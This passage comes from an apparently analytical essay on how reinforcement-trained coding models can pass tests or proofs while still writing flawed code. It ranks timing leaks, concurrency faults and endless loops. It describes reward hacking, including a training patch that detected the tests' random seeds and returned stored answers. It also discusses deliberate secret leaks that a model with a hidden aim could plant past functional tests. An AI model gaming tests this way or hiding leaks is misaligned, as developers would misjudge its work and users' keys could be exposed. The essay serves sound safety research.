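| 3 | Timing leaks | Faster code, if the score rewards speed | No | Stolen keys and passwords |
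| 4 | Running time and memory | Simpler invariants | Yes, if the inputs are large enough | Outages and unusable programs |
| 5 | Changes to other data, unwanted output | Usually little | Often, if the tests look for them | From none to severe |
| 6 | Endless loops | Avoids the whole problem | Yes, usually on the first run | No answer |

Concurrency and crashes rank first because a failure may occur only under one interleaving in a million, or after a power cut between two particular writes, and can destroy data permanently. Nobody has shown that optimization makes verified code worse in either respect. The best evidence concerns running time and memory, which rank lower because a developer can find most of those failures by running the program on a large input, and can usually see at once that something is wrong.

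Endless loops matter least, even though they save the model the most work. The first test that runs the program for a few seconds exposes them, so they could ruin a training run without ever reaching a user.

The ranking also depends on the program. In a cryptographic library, timing leaks come first because nearly every function handles a secret. The top row does not apply to a single-threaded program that stores nothing on disk.

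The table omits deliberate leaks because their rank depends on the model's aim. They belong at the bottom if the model optimizes only for a high score, but at the top if it has a further aim, since functional tests will not reveal them and the model can choose the most damaging secret to leak.

### Do models simply imitate sensible programmers?

One could object that this overstates the danger, because language models learn from code that people wrote, and people seldom write perverse programs. The HumanEval result supports the objection, and Rajan offers more support. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to produce wrong patches without seeing the true fix, 31% of the patches that passed the tests were the true fix. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the correct one. Of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, model reviewers judged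 only 12 to be wrong.

Reinforcement learning starts with a model trained by imitation, which writes mostly sensible code, and then moves it away from imitation. Training strengthens whatever passes, so when honest solutions rarely pass, shortcuts make up more of what it strengthens. Tan's model began with an average reward of 0.022, so it had very few honest successes to learn from.

The examples that models imitate can also contain shortcuts. Rajan ran 873 patches from an open coding model's training data, all of which had passed their tests. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong. One checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

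The objection also works better for some omissions than for others. Imitation is a good defense against endless searches and PINs hidden in return values, because sensible programmers do not write those. But they do compare secret tokens with an early exit, update shared counters without a lock, and write binary searches that overflow, like the one in Java's standard library. Expert cryptographers wrote the reference code that contained the division behind KyberSlash. A model that perfectly imitated good programmers would still make the mistakes in the top three rows of the table, and a proof of functional correctness would not reveal them.

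Running time is an intermediate case. Models have learned the fast algorithms as well as programmers have. But a programmer asked for merge sort would rarely submit bubble sort, whereas models in the ALGOVERI benchmark sometimes used a different algorithm from the one the prompt named.
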